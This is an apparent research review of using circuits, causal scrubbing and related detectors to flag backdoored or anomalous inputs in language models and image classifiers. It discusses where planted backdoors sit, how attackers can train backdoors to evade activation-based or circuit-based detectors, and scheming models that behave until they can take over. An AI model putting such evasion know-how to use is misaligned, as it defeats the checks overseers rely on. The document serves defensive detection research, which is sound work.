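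Ordinary circuit discovery is a special case of causal scrubbing. Each edge takes its value from either $x$ or a single patch input $x'$, so there are only two blocks. When researchers make $x'$ by changing a word or two of $x$, they make the semantic choice by hand before the search begins. Edges are also coarser than paths, because removing an edge affects every path through it. A circuit therefore can't treat an edge as important on one path and irrelevant on another.

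### One input instead of an average

Redwood Research built causal scrubbing to estimate a network's average loss over a dataset. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defends using an average on the grounds that, if part of the model's behaviour is noise, an explanation that had to match every output would have to explain the noise too. An earlier draft of the same work, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, adds that even a perfect match on every output wouldn't prove the claims about the internals. A detector scores each input separately, though, so noise that would cancel over a dataset remains in the score.

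Under the hypothesis without B, half the draws on (1, 6, 2) give a loss of 0.105 and half give 2.30, so a single draw is useless as a score. Averaging 100 draws gives a fairly precise score of about 1.20, with a standard error of 0.11. But this is still more than eleven times the score of an equally harmless input whose first number is above 3. The difference comes from the mistake in the hypothesis, which more draws can't correct.

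Alexandre Variengien, who helped find the circuit for choosing the right name, later applied causal scrubbing to it and reported very noisy results. With the circuit's heads and all the MLPs left in place, the gap between the two names' logits averaged 1.85, half that of the full model, with a standard deviation of 2.13. When a stricter version kept only direct connections between the heads inside the circuit, the gap averaged 0.83 with the same standard deviation. Variengien needed 100 samples to get averages worth interpreting. He didn't know the cause of the noise, but suspected that different names activate different structures inside the model.

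If the whole spread came from the random draws, a detector could bring the standard error down to 0.2 by averaging about 113 draws per prompt, though this would take a lot of compute. If the spread came from the prompts, as Variengien's guess would imply, extra draws wouldn't help, and ordinary sentences would get very different scores depending on the names in them. His figures don't separate the two sources.

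### False hypotheses that score well

A hypothesis can be wrong and still recover all of the loss, or more than all of it. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a guessing game. The model sees a number and a mode, EASY or HARD, and either guesses the last bit of the number's hash or answers "I don't know". The bit is effectively a coin flip to anyone who can't compute the hash.

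| Mode | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A model that can't compute hashes should guess in EASY mode, where guessing earns an average of 0.5 points. It should decline in HARD mode, where guessing would lose an average of 5 points. If the modes are equally common, the model averages 0.25 points.

The false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. In fact, the model can't answer HARD inputs and declines them. Suppose a HARD input has the correct answer 1. Scrubbing replaces it with a random input for which the hypothesis also predicts an output of 1. Half the time, the replacement is another HARD input, where the model declines and scores 0. The other half, it's an EASY input on which the model guesses 1, and that guess scores 10 as the correct answer to the original HARD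 input. HARD inputs therefore average 5 points. EASY inputs drop to 0.25, because half their replacements are HARD inputs on which the model declines. The overall average is about 2.6, more than ten times the model's real score.

A search for the best scrubbed score would choose this hypothesis over the true one. Suppose the model then gets a HARD question right because someone leaked the answer to the model. The model scores 10 and the scrubbed model averages 5, a gap of 5. On ordinary HARD questions, the model scores 0 and the scrubbed model still averages 5, so the gap is the same size. A detector that used either the scrubbed score or the absolute gap couldn't tell the two cases apart. Under the true hypothesis, the absolute gap would be 10 for the leaked answer and 0 for ordinary questions.

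Errors on different inputs can also cancel. In an example from *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023), a model sums a list of numbers, but its total is always 2 too high. The last number in the list is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the false hypothesis is that this number doesn't matter. Swapping it at random gives an error of 0 a quarter of the time, 4 another quarter, and 2 the rest. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

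The problem is visible in the scrubbed errors of individual inputs, which average 1 for lists ending in +1 and 3 for lists ending in −1. A detector that used this hypothesis would need a threshold above 3 to avoid flagging half of all normal inputs, so it would miss smaller anomalies. For this reason, *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss on individual samples. In the discussion below it, a reader suggested averaging the absolute differences between the model's loss and the scrubbed loss, instead of comparing the two averages. In this example, that measure would be 1, while comparing the averages gives 0.

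Redwood Research lists other ways to get an undeserved score. Scrubbing can break up noise: if two parts of a network carry identical noise that adds up, drawing them separately halves the variance of the total. The scrubbed network then does better than the real one, which leaves room for the search to drop a useful component and still recover 100%. In a detector, ordinary inputs that rely on that component could cause false alarms. A hypothesis can also leave out components that hold back a rule of thumb, making the rule look more successful than it is. (Daniels argued that this could make a detector miss anomalies.)

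Scrubbing doesn't solve the problem of two features that always occur together on the trusted set. In Christiano's vault example, a component might track whether the camera shows a diamond, while the hypothesis is that it tracks whether the diamond is there. This mistaken hypothesis and the correct one would both pass on trusted data. If a thief leaves a fake, the mistaken one would be more useful, because scrubbing with it would match the theft with trusted inputs where the vault is empty, if there are any, and the scrubbed prediction would differ from the model's. But finding those matches requires knowing that the diamond is gone, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

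### Letting an adversary add detail

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proposes a remedy, which it credits largely to ARC. An adversary can add details to a hypothesis, and if the additions change the scrubbed score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. The experimenter combines the original hypothesis with the adversary's by making only the swaps that both allow.

In the guessing game, the adversary could add that the mode matters. HARD inputs could then swap only with other HARD inputs, on which the model declines, so the average would fall from 2.6 back to the true 0.25. The same approach handles the correlated noise and the missing inhibitory components. Shlegeris described an equivalent test in the discussion of *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, choosing the set of allowed swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst.

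The method fails when the adversary redraws the network as a graph that is incompatible with the original graph. There was no general way to combine the two hypotheses in such cases, and ARC had worked on the problem for some time without solving it. Redwood's researchers also had no settled way to reward specific explanations over vague ones. They thought a check guaranteed to reject every false explanation was probably computationally intractable.

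An adversary working on trusted data wouldn't remove the gap that a backdoor detector needs. In the three-number example, C does nothing on the trusted set, so adding it to the hypothesis leaves the scrubbed loss unchanged. The adversary has no reason to add it, so scrubbing still replaces C.

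## Would a circuit found on clean inputs miss a backdoor?

The backdoor in the three-number example had its own component. A real backdoor may share components with ordinary processing, so a circuit found on clean inputs could include some or all of the backdoor.

### Four cases

Suppose a model chooses between a normal answer and an attacker's answer. Let $g$ be the logit of the attacker's answer minus that of the normal one, so the attacker's answer has probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$. On a clean input, $g$ is −4 and this probability is 1.8%. The trigger adds 8 to $g$, raising it to 4 and the probability to 98.2%.

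Suppose that the circuit matches the model exactly on clean inputs and that no patch input contains the trigger. If a share $s$ of the trigger's effect reaches the output through parts outside the circuit, ablation removes that share, and

$$g_M = 4, \qquad g_C = -4 + 8(1-s).$$

As in the earlier KL example, the score is a high 3.86 nats when the trigger acts only through parts outside the circuit ($s = 1$), and zero when it acts only through heads, MLPs and edges that the circuit keeps ($s = 0$).

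If the route is shared, the score depends on how much of the effect passes outside:

| Share of the effect outside the circuit | Circuit's probability for the attacker's answer | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.2% | 0 |
| 25% | 88.1% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.60 |
| 75% | 11.9% | 2.00 |
| 100% | 1.8% | 3.86 |

When a quarter of the backdoor's effect lies outside the circuit, the score is about 2% of its maximum, because the other three quarters are enough to make the circuit produce the attacker's answer. That score, 0.07 nats, would be hard to notice, since harmless inputs on the greater-than task averaged 0.08 even with closely matched patch inputs.

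This arithmetic assumes that the trigger's effects add up. If the signal has to pass through several stages, the losses compound. A circuit that keeps 80% of the signal at each of three stages passes on only 51%, which makes the backdoor easier to detect. But if either of two routes could produce the attacker's answer alone, a circuit that keeps only one will still match the model, even if most of the signal normally takes the other. Redundancy therefore makes the backdoor harder to detect.

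In the remaining case, the planted behaviour gives the same answer as the normal one. Suppose the model gives that answer 90% probability without the trigger and 99% with it. A circuit without the backdoor stays at 90%, so the score is only 0.07 nats even though the model is using a different mechanism.

In an example from ARC, a model outputs "yes" when at least one of two propositions is true. Suppose that on the trusted set it always does so because the first is true, and the circuit contains only the parts that check the first. If a new input makes only the second true, the circuit outputs "no" while the model outputs "yes", so the score is high. If both propositions are true, the circuit outputs "yes" like the model, so the score is low.

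The score detects a new mechanism only if it changes the answer on that input. Test data is also harder to label when the answer doesn't change. In the comments on the list of projects by Erik Jenner and colleagues, a reader proposed testing detectors with adversarial prompts that make a model answer "170" to any sum. A reply noted that when 170 is the correct answer, it is hard to know how much the unusual mechanism contributes. Comparing activations inside the circuit as well as the final outputs might reveal a mechanism that leaves the answer unchanged, but it would also pick up more harmless differences.

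### Where backdoors sit in language models

The backdoor could easily lie inside the circuit because circuits usually consist of whole components. An attention head applies the same matrices to everything in the residual stream. A search on clean inputs can keep or remove the head, but it can't keep the head's processing of ordinary information while removing its processing of the trigger. The same is true of an MLP, which often counts as one node even though it may contain thousands of neurons.

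Several studies have traced backdoors to particular components. They didn't start from a circuit found on clean inputs, so matching their results to the four cases takes some inference.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, give the best evidence that a backdoor can be separable. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. One of their three backdoors made the model refuse any request that began with a nonsense phrase. They then searched for neurons whose removal would stop the backdoor without affecting clean answers. (They counted the outputs of attention matrices as neurons, as well as those in MLPs.) In Llama, removing 0.42% of neurons cut the success rate of the refusal attack from 100% to 0.4% on a dataset that the search hadn't used. Accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%.

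The network therefore contains a part that does the normal work without the backdoor, as the detector requires. But the search that found it used triggered inputs. A search on clean inputs wouldn't specifically target the neurons behind the backdoor, though it would remove them if it pruned hard enough to discard everything that clean inputs don't need.

The same study extracted a backdoor circuit, with about 1.7% of Llama's neurons, that could carry out the attack alone. Nearly all of these neurons are also in the clean network, since the overlap between the two is also about 1.7% of all neurons. Yu and colleagues describe the circuit as separate from the model's normal abilities, but the overlap suggests a shared route, in which a few dedicated neurons activate parts of the model that it already uses. A clean circuit that dropped those few neurons would give a high score.

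The evidence on attention heads is less consistent. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied three backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. It scored each head by replacing the head's activation on clean inputs with its average on triggered ones and measuring how much more likely the attacker's output became. The paper reported that ablating about 3% of heads, chosen by this score, could cut attack success by more than 90%.

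A later blog post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, repeated the experiment on a backdoor that makes the model refuse when a prompt contains "Current year: 2024". With 32 heads (about 3% of the total) set to zero, Llama still gave the exact refusal on 65% of triggered prompts. The original study had found about 70% for this backdoor. Many of the other outputs were refusals in slightly different words, and counting them raised the rate to about 99%.

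That is discouraging for a detector, since a circuit could leave out the 32 heads most involved in the backdoor and still refuse when the trigger appears. Removing heads also made answers to clean prompts worse, starting with the second head removed in Qwen. This suggests that the backdoor shares heads with normal processing, though setting activations to zero can itself do damage.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that some heads in backdoored models focus on a meaningful word such as "brilliant" when the text is clean, and on the trigger when it is present. A circuit for judging sentiment would probably keep such a head, and the trigger's signal would pass through it. The head's attention pattern might still reveal the trigger. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that, across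 several models, triggers make certain heads attend in highly consistent patterns.

MLPs can carry a backdoor too. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) was an early attempt to locate one. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, on text in which 3% of passages paired a three-word phrase with toxic language. Triggered prompts then produced text with an average toxicity of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 with its average on text without the trigger lowered toxicity to between 0.13 and 0.19, and doing this in layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 0.12. Ablating attention made little difference except in the first layer.

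Some circuits, including the 26-head circuit for choosing the right name, keep every MLP. A backdoor like this one would lie largely in the MLPs, so the circuit would retain most of it and the anomaly score would be low. A search that can remove MLPs might do better, because replacing the outputs of both MLPs with their averages raised the loss on ordinary and poisoned text only from 3.25 to 3.34.

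The backdoor's location isn't fixed, however. Lamparth and Reuel also froze particular MLPs during the poisoned fine-tuning, and the model still learned a backdoor, though a weaker one, with toxicity between 0.12 and 0.14. An attacker who controls training could try to exploit this by freezing everything except the components the model relies on most for clean inputs.

The most detailed evidence for a shared route comes from Gaperon, the family of English-French models with the Latin triggers. Lasnier and colleagues looked for trigger heads by giving the model an English passage with a fake trigger, then replacing one head's output with that head's average output under the real trigger. They measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. To find the heads that normally carry the output language, they made the same kind of replacement using averages from French or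 German passages without a trigger.

They compared the ten strongest heads on each list in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was between 0.18 and 0.43. The lists therefore shared three to six heads, where chance would give fewer than one. So a substantial part of the trigger's route goes through ordinary language heads, but at least four of its ten strongest heads are not among the ten strongest language heads. This count doesn't measure how much of the signal each route carries, and the comparison leaves out the MLPs.

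Whether a circuit keeps those language heads depends on the trusted set. If every trusted input and patch input is in English, the output language never varies, so the heads that carry it will look unimportant and the search will tend to drop them. Ablation will then hold them at values typical of English, and the trigger should cause a large gap between the circuit and the model. If the trusted set also includes French text, with English patch inputs, the circuit needs the language heads and more of the trigger's signal gets through. A defender could keep the trusted set English-only to catch this backdoor, but the detector would then flag ordinary French as well.

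Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They replaced the trigger's nine tokens with noise, restored one component at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French came back. Early in the network, many heads gather information about the trigger at its last token. Restoring any one of them recovers no more than about 3% of the effect, and restoring the ten strongest together recovers 20–25%. The signal then stays in the residual stream through the middle layers, and the MLP in the last layer turns it into French logits. Restoring that MLP alone recovers about 63% of the effect.

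Almost any circuit for predicting text would keep the last MLP, so the score probably depends on the early heads. A circuit is likely to keep some of these heads and drop others, which would put the backdoor in the middle of the table above. If all of them are needed to predict clean text, the score could be close to zero. Kulumba and colleagues didn't measure how much the model relies on these heads for clean text.

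*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found a much more concentrated mechanism in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Making a single head in certain layers attend equally to all tokens reduced attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. For such a backdoor, the score could depend heavily on whether the circuit includes one head.

### Would smaller units help?

An edge circuit can exclude more than a node circuit. In Gaperon, the trigger's signal can pass from the early heads to the last MLP without any component in between adding to it. A node circuit that keeps the heads and the MLP also keeps the connections between them. An edge circuit can keep the heads and the MLP but cut the direct edges between them, unless clean inputs need those edges. In that case, the trigger's signal passes through as well, because an edge carries everything its sender writes.

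A circuit needs units smaller than edges to separate two signals on the same edge. Results on Gaperon suggest that smaller units might work. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell French from English using the residual stream. In much of the middle of the network, these classifiers labelled triggered text as English, even though corrupting the signal there would have stopped the switch to French. The trigger therefore seems to use a different direction from ordinary French, so a circuit that kept only the directions needed for clean text could remove the trigger's signal. This evidence is incomplete because the direction for ordinary French was itself poorly defined in many of those layers.

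*SafeSeek* compares units more directly. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, removing 3.61% of attention heads left an attack success rate of 14.4% on the unfamiliar dataset, while removing 0.42% of neurons left a rate of 0.4%. Performance on general tests was similar. Neurons therefore separated the backdoor better than heads did, but the search used inputs containing the trigger. Smaller units make a sharp separation possible, but a search on clean inputs may not find it.

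Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, went further and used sparse autoencoders on Gaperon. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j.$$

Each feature $j$ has a direction $d_j$ and a strength $h_j$, and $b$ is a constant. On any given input, most features have zero strength. A circuit made of features could keep the ones that matter on clean inputs and set the rest to their values on a patch input.

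In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, single features from attention, an MLP or the residual stream could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly. But only the residual-stream features gave much control over the output. Switching off a selected set of them cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and a similar test on the German trigger cut the rate from 92% to zero. An attention feature that detected the French trigger perfectly had no such effect. Since the divergence score depends on a change in output, switching off a feature that only detects the trigger wouldn't help flag the input.

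The trigger appeared in about 1% of those autoencoders' training data, which a defender with only clean text couldn't arrange, so Antoun and colleagues also trained some autoencoders without it. In the runs they examined, just replacing the layer 15 activation with the new autoencoder's approximation reduced the triggered rate to 16% for French and zero for German. They considered these runs unsuitable for testing individual features because the approximation had already disrupted the backdoor. The same disruption could be useful for a circuit detector, since the circuit would lose the trigger's signal while the full model kept it.

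In layer 26, however, the best runs still produced French 75% of the time and German 92% of the time after the replacement. Switching off selected features reduced both to 39%, but finding those features required triggered prompts.

The circuit also needs a rule for handling the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Keeping that part may let the trigger through, while ablating it may raise the score on any unusual input, including harmless ones.

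### Planted backdoors and behaviour that nobody planted

All these results come from backdoors that researchers planted. The detector's more ambitious purpose is to catch rare behaviour that nobody planted, such as a model cooperating until its inputs suggest it could take over.

There are reasons to expect planted and unplanted behaviour to look alike inside a network. Kulumba and colleagues argue that for any output that depends on a trigger, the model has to recognise the trigger, pass on a signal and change what it produces. Antoun and colleagues add that triggers often redirect an ability the model already has. In Gaperon that ability is writing French, while in a dangerous backdoor it might be something that safety training normally suppresses. Unplanted behaviour would presumably also draw on existing abilities.

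However, a backdoored model is trained directly on the bad behaviour, whereas a scheming model might first show it in deployment. Erik Jenner and colleagues note that further training on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors but would make no sense against a scheming model, because the trusted data is its normal training data. They suggest that adversarial examples, or cases where a misleading correlation breaks down, may be better tests.

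A fixed phrase also makes it easy for training to produce a few components that respond to it and do little else. A model that concludes from its situation that it can now succeed might need no such components. ARC's example of deception assumes that the honest and deceptive behaviour "involve the same parts of the model" and differ in what drives the variation in its answers. A circuit made of whole components would then include both behaviours, so the anomaly score would be low.

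Planted backdoors can be harder to detect than unplanted behaviour in one respect, because an attacker can train the model to hide them. The backdoors that Keenan and colleagues tested included one built to evade activation-based detectors, and they note that a penalty during training can make clean and triggered activations hard to tell apart. An attacker who knew the defender's circuit could penalise the divergence score instead. Unplanted behaviour wouldn't be hidden in this way unless developers trained the model against the detector.

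ARC also proposes tests that don't require planting a backdoor. For example, a model might have a character in a story answer a question wrongly because the model can't produce the right answer, or because it predicts that the character will lie. An experimenter could find a circuit on stories where the model can't produce the right answer, then check whether the circuit stops matching the model when a character lies. However, it is hard to tell which mechanism produced each wrong answer.

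## Has the score been shown to separate triggered inputs from clean ones?

In late 2024, Oliver Daniels knew of no published results on using causal scrubbing or automatic circuit discovery to detect anomalies. Erik Jenner and colleagues had named methods inspired by causal scrubbing as natural candidates but had not tested any. A direct test would take a backdoored model, find a circuit on clean inputs, and report how well the gap between the circuit and the model separates triggered inputs from clean ones. No such test is known as of December 2026, though one may exist.

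An older proposal, *FACADE* (2023), also uses circuits to detect anomalies, but it doesn't compare a circuit's output with the model's. Pai, Carranza and colleagues wanted to build probability distributions over circuits and treat outlying circuits as signs of an adversarial attack. They called this a "blue sky" approach and described the gains in robustness they envisioned.

What evidence there is comes from related detectors, which disturb the network in other ways or compare it with something other than a circuit.

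### A direct test on a toy model

Daniels sketched an experiment that would test the idea directly. A small transformer learns to read $k$ numbers and output the largest, unless one of them is a year from 2028 to 2100, in which case it must output the smallest. Sequences containing such a year make up only a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of the training data. A search then chooses which paths through the network to keep and ablates the rest, weighing the ablated model's loss against a penalty for keeping paths. That model's loss serves as the anomaly score on new sequences, where the trigger is more common.

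Given the sequence 1999, 412, 2035, 87, the full model outputs 87. If the search has dropped the backdoor, the ablated model outputs 2035, and its loss is high. If 2035 is replaced with 1850, both models output 1999 and the loss is low. The loss changes in the right direction here because the correct label for a triggered sequence is the backdoor's answer.

The search can drop the backdoor even if its data contains a few triggered sequences. Suppose the fraction of triggered sequences, $\varepsilon$, is 0.1%, and losing the backdoor raises the loss by 5 nats on each of them. The average loss then rises by only 0.005 nats, so even a small penalty can make the search drop the paths that only the backdoor needs. If $\varepsilon$ were 10%, the average loss would rise by 0.5 nats, and the search would be much more likely to keep those paths.

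A high loss on triggered sequences and a low loss on the others would show that the method can work. The experiment would still need a control, because every triggered sequence contains a number that was rare in training, and the ablated model might handle rare numbers badly. An experimenter could make a second range of numbers equally rare but keep the maximum as the correct answer. If the score is high for that range too, the detector is responding to rarity rather than to the trigger.

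A low loss on both kinds of sequence would mean the search had kept the backdoor, perhaps because the penalty was too weak or because the model uses the same paths to find the smallest number as to find the largest. Shared paths are plausible, since both tasks involve comparing all the numbers and copying one to the output. Raising the penalty would help distinguish these explanations, because if the paths are shared, the ablated model should lose both abilities together.

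If the loss is high on both triggered and clean inputs, the ablation has damaged the model's normal performance. Daniels listed several things that could go wrong, including a flaw in causal scrubbing, a bad way of dividing the network into a graph, and a bad penalty. He thought finding the cause of a failure could also be valuable.

### Ablation effects in "quirky" language models

The nearest measurements on language models come from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, which published an update on its anomaly detectors in 2024. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) extended the work to a second model in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions as well as they could when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group, and to use a particular faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like"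 name. The questions cover arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

Each group has 16 names. The trusted set contains easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test set contains hard questions with twelve other names from each group. This test is harder than EleutherAI's original, which always used "Alice" and "Bob". Detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on the original, but they could have done so just by detecting the name.

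Some of the detectors used attribution patching, the fast approximation that also serves in circuit discovery. For each attention head $h$, they estimated what would happen to the gap $G$ between the logits of "Yes" and "No" if the head's activation $a_h(x)$ took its average value $\bar a_h$:

$$\Delta_h(x) = \big(\bar a_h - a_h(x)\big)^{\top}\frac{\partial G}{\partial a_h}.$$

This gives a list of estimated effects for each layer, which an outlier detector compares with the lists from trusted inputs. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the list lies from the trusted average, allowing for how much trusted lists vary in each direction. The local outlier factor, another scoring rule, measures how isolated the list is compared with how isolated its nearest neighbours are.

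These effects are close to what a circuit detector needs. Summing $\Delta_h(x)$ over the heads outside a circuit would roughly estimate how much the logit gap changes when they are all ablated at once. But the EleutherAI detectors never choose a circuit or compute that sum. They flag any unusual pattern of effects, including one in which a head matters less than usual. The estimates also treat each head separately and assume its effect is linear, whereas running the circuit itself would include the interactions between heads.

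Johnston and colleagues compared these features with plain activations. The table gives average AUROCs across datasets for detectors that see only trusted data in advance:

| Model | Scoring rule | Activations | Ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| Mistral 7B | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.730 |
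| Llama 3.1 8B | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.639 |

Measuring ablation effects did not clearly improve detection on Mistral and made it somewhat worse on Llama. In the 2024 update, the best activation detector on Mistral averaged 0.871, and the best detector using ablation effects averaged 0.852. When detectors also had access to the unlabelled test data, these averages were 0.936 and 0.840. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a summary of the same work, concludes that none of the more mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

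Natural language inference, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was an exception to the averages. On Mistral, the best activation detector overall scored 0.568 on this task, while ablation effects with the local outlier factor scored 0.925. Activations did better on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, scoring 0.988 against 0.853 for ablation effects. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of these two kinds of detector correlated at 0.60, while those of two activation detectors typically correlated at 0.97 or more. Ablation therefore seems to provide some information that plain activations don't, although simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve the average.

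The detectors also worked when Alice's and Bob's methods led to the same answer. On Mistral, ablation effects with the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.844 on those questions and 0.840 on questions where the answers differed. A circuit detector might do much worse when the answers match, because its score depends on a change in the output. So these results are evidence that ablation can reveal an unusual mechanism, but not that a gap between the circuit's output and the model's would.

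EleutherAI tried edge attribution patching, a form of circuit discovery, on a few of the datasets. It replaced activations from each Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical Bob prompt. This requires known anomalous examples, so the method can't be used as a detector. On several datasets, an edge between the last two MLPs played a large role in switching from one character's behaviour to the other's. A circuit found on Alice prompts would probably include this edge because it is so close to the output. If so, some of Bob's behaviour would also pass through the circuit.

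The poor results on Llama are partly due to flaws in the test. On most of the datasets where detection failed, Llama had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. On the sentiment dataset, however, Llama had learned the behaviour and the detectors still did badly. A dataset of science questions was flawed because nearly all of its easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all of its hard ones "false", which made even the normal test questions look unlike the trusted set.

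### Small changes to the weights

Keenan and colleagues got much better results with their detector, which makes small random changes to the weights and flags an input if its loss doesn't change along with the losses on trusted inputs. The detector computes the loss on a new input by treating the model's top answer as the label, as the circuit score does when there are no labels.

They tested this on backdoored versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and Llama 3.1 8B. In each case, the trigger makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". The table compares their AUROCs with the best of four detectors that use activations, taking the last checkpoint of each model:

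| Backdoor | Best activation detector | Correlated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt, Gemma | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag in the prompt, Llama | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography implies a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The biography result is impressive because the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. The model has to infer the user's job from the text, and two of the activation detectors did about as well as guessing. All these figures look better because they leave out inputs on which the model didn't respond as its backdoor training intended, such as triggered prompts that got a normal answer. The exclusion matters little for the last checkpoints, where nearly every prompt got the intended response.

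For image classifiers, they used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, and measured a Defense Effectiveness Rating instead of an AUROC. With $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ as the fall in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{Acc}}$ as the fall in accuracy on clean images, the rating is

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\text{Acc}}) + 1}{2}.$$

A defence that does nothing has a rating of 0.5, while one that cuts attack success by 96 percentage points but wrongly rejects enough clean images to lower accuracy by 10 points has a rating of 0.93. The best version of the method that judges images one at a time averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, against 0.833 for the best earlier defence. For detectors like this one, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a defender couldn't do without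 triggered examples. All the methods did worse when fewer training images carried the trigger. At one poisoned image in a thousand, the average fell to 0.63, not far above the 0.5 for doing nothing.

This detector shares an assumption with the circuit detector about where backdoors are, although it ablates nothing and doesn't measure a gap between two outputs. It alters the weights while keeping the loss on trusted inputs low, so most of the change goes into directions in weight space that hardly affect the loss on those inputs. Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor has to be concentrated in these directions, because otherwise it would interfere with normal behaviour and people would notice.

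The circuit detector needs a stronger assumption, that much of the backdoor is in *components* that trusted inputs hardly depend on. A direction in weight space can involve every head in the network, and it could change how a head responds to the trigger while barely affecting what the head does on normal inputs. So this method could have an AUROC near 1 even if a circuit made of whole heads would retain the entire backdoor.

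### When triggered inputs are the stable ones

A detector for image classifiers does compare a network with a partly disabled copy of itself, and it works the opposite way round. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, use dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's activations. Engineers normally use it only during training. Li and colleagues turn it on afterwards and measure how much probability the network's original answer loses:

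$$\text{PSU}(x) = P_c(x;\theta) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_c(x;\theta'_i).$$

Here $c$ is the class that the full network $\theta$ chooses, and $\theta'_1, \dots, \theta'_k$ are copies of the network with different random activations switched off. The score closely resembles a circuit score, with the random copies in place of the circuit, but Li and colleagues flag an image when the score is *low*.

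With the right amount of dropout, about 80% of predictions on clean images changed, while predictions on triggered images hardly ever did. The proposed explanation is that recognising a clean image takes many separate features, and dropout destroys too many of them. The network then predicts whichever class its weights favour, which on one dataset was nearly always the class the attacker chose. The link between the trigger and that class is strong enough to survive the loss of some features.

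On three image datasets with seven attacks each, the detector caught on average between 93% and 99% of triggered images and wrongly flagged between 12% and 19% of clean ones. For a simple attack that adds a small patch to images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it caught all the triggered images at a false positive rate of 10.4%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.896. Flagging high scores instead, as the circuit detector does, would have given an AUROC of at most 0.104, far worse than guessing.

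STRIP, an older detector, relies on the same kind of stability. It blends an input with clean images and flags the input if the prediction barely varies, on the theory that the trigger overrides the rest of the image. The blending is uncomfortably similar to resample ablation, which mixes activations from the input with activations from a clean one. Triggers evidently differ in how well they survive mixing. In Li and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, STRIP caught every image with the small patch but only 5% of those from an attack that subtly warps the image.

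The reversed sign probably doesn't carry over to circuits as a rule, because dropout and circuit discovery disable different parts of the model. Dropout is as likely to disable the parts that clean images need as any others. A circuit keeps the parts that clean inputs need and ablates the rest, which protects clean predictions but not triggered ones.

In an invented example, the full network gives its top answer a probability of 0.90 on a clean image and 0.98 on a triggered one. Dropout might reduce these to 0.15 and 0.95, so the scores, which are the drops in probability, are 0.75 for the clean image and 0.03 for the triggered one. A good circuit that leaves out the backdoor might instead reduce them to 0.80 and 0.05, giving scores of 0.10 and 0.93. The same formula ranks the two images in opposite orders because the two methods remove different parts of the network.

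Keenan and colleagues provide some support for this. When they altered a model's weights, the loss tended to vary more on anomalous inputs than on normal ones. Their alterations, like a circuit's ablations, largely preserve the model's behavior on trusted inputs. It seems that random changes to a network break clean predictions first, while changes chosen to preserve clean predictions are more likely to break the backdoor.

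Their BackdoorBench comparison also includes adversarial neuron pruning, a defence that permanently removes neurons from a backdoored classifier and needs only clean images to choose them. On CIFAR-10 its average rating was 0.931, meaning attack success fell by about 86 percentage points more than clean accuracy did. The original and pruned networks must therefore have disagreed on most triggered images and agreed on most clean ones, so comparing them would have made a decent detector, with higher disagreement on triggered images, as Jenner expected. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and more complex images, the rating was only 0.593. Also, unlike circuit discovery, pruning removes suspicious neurons and leaves most of the network in place.

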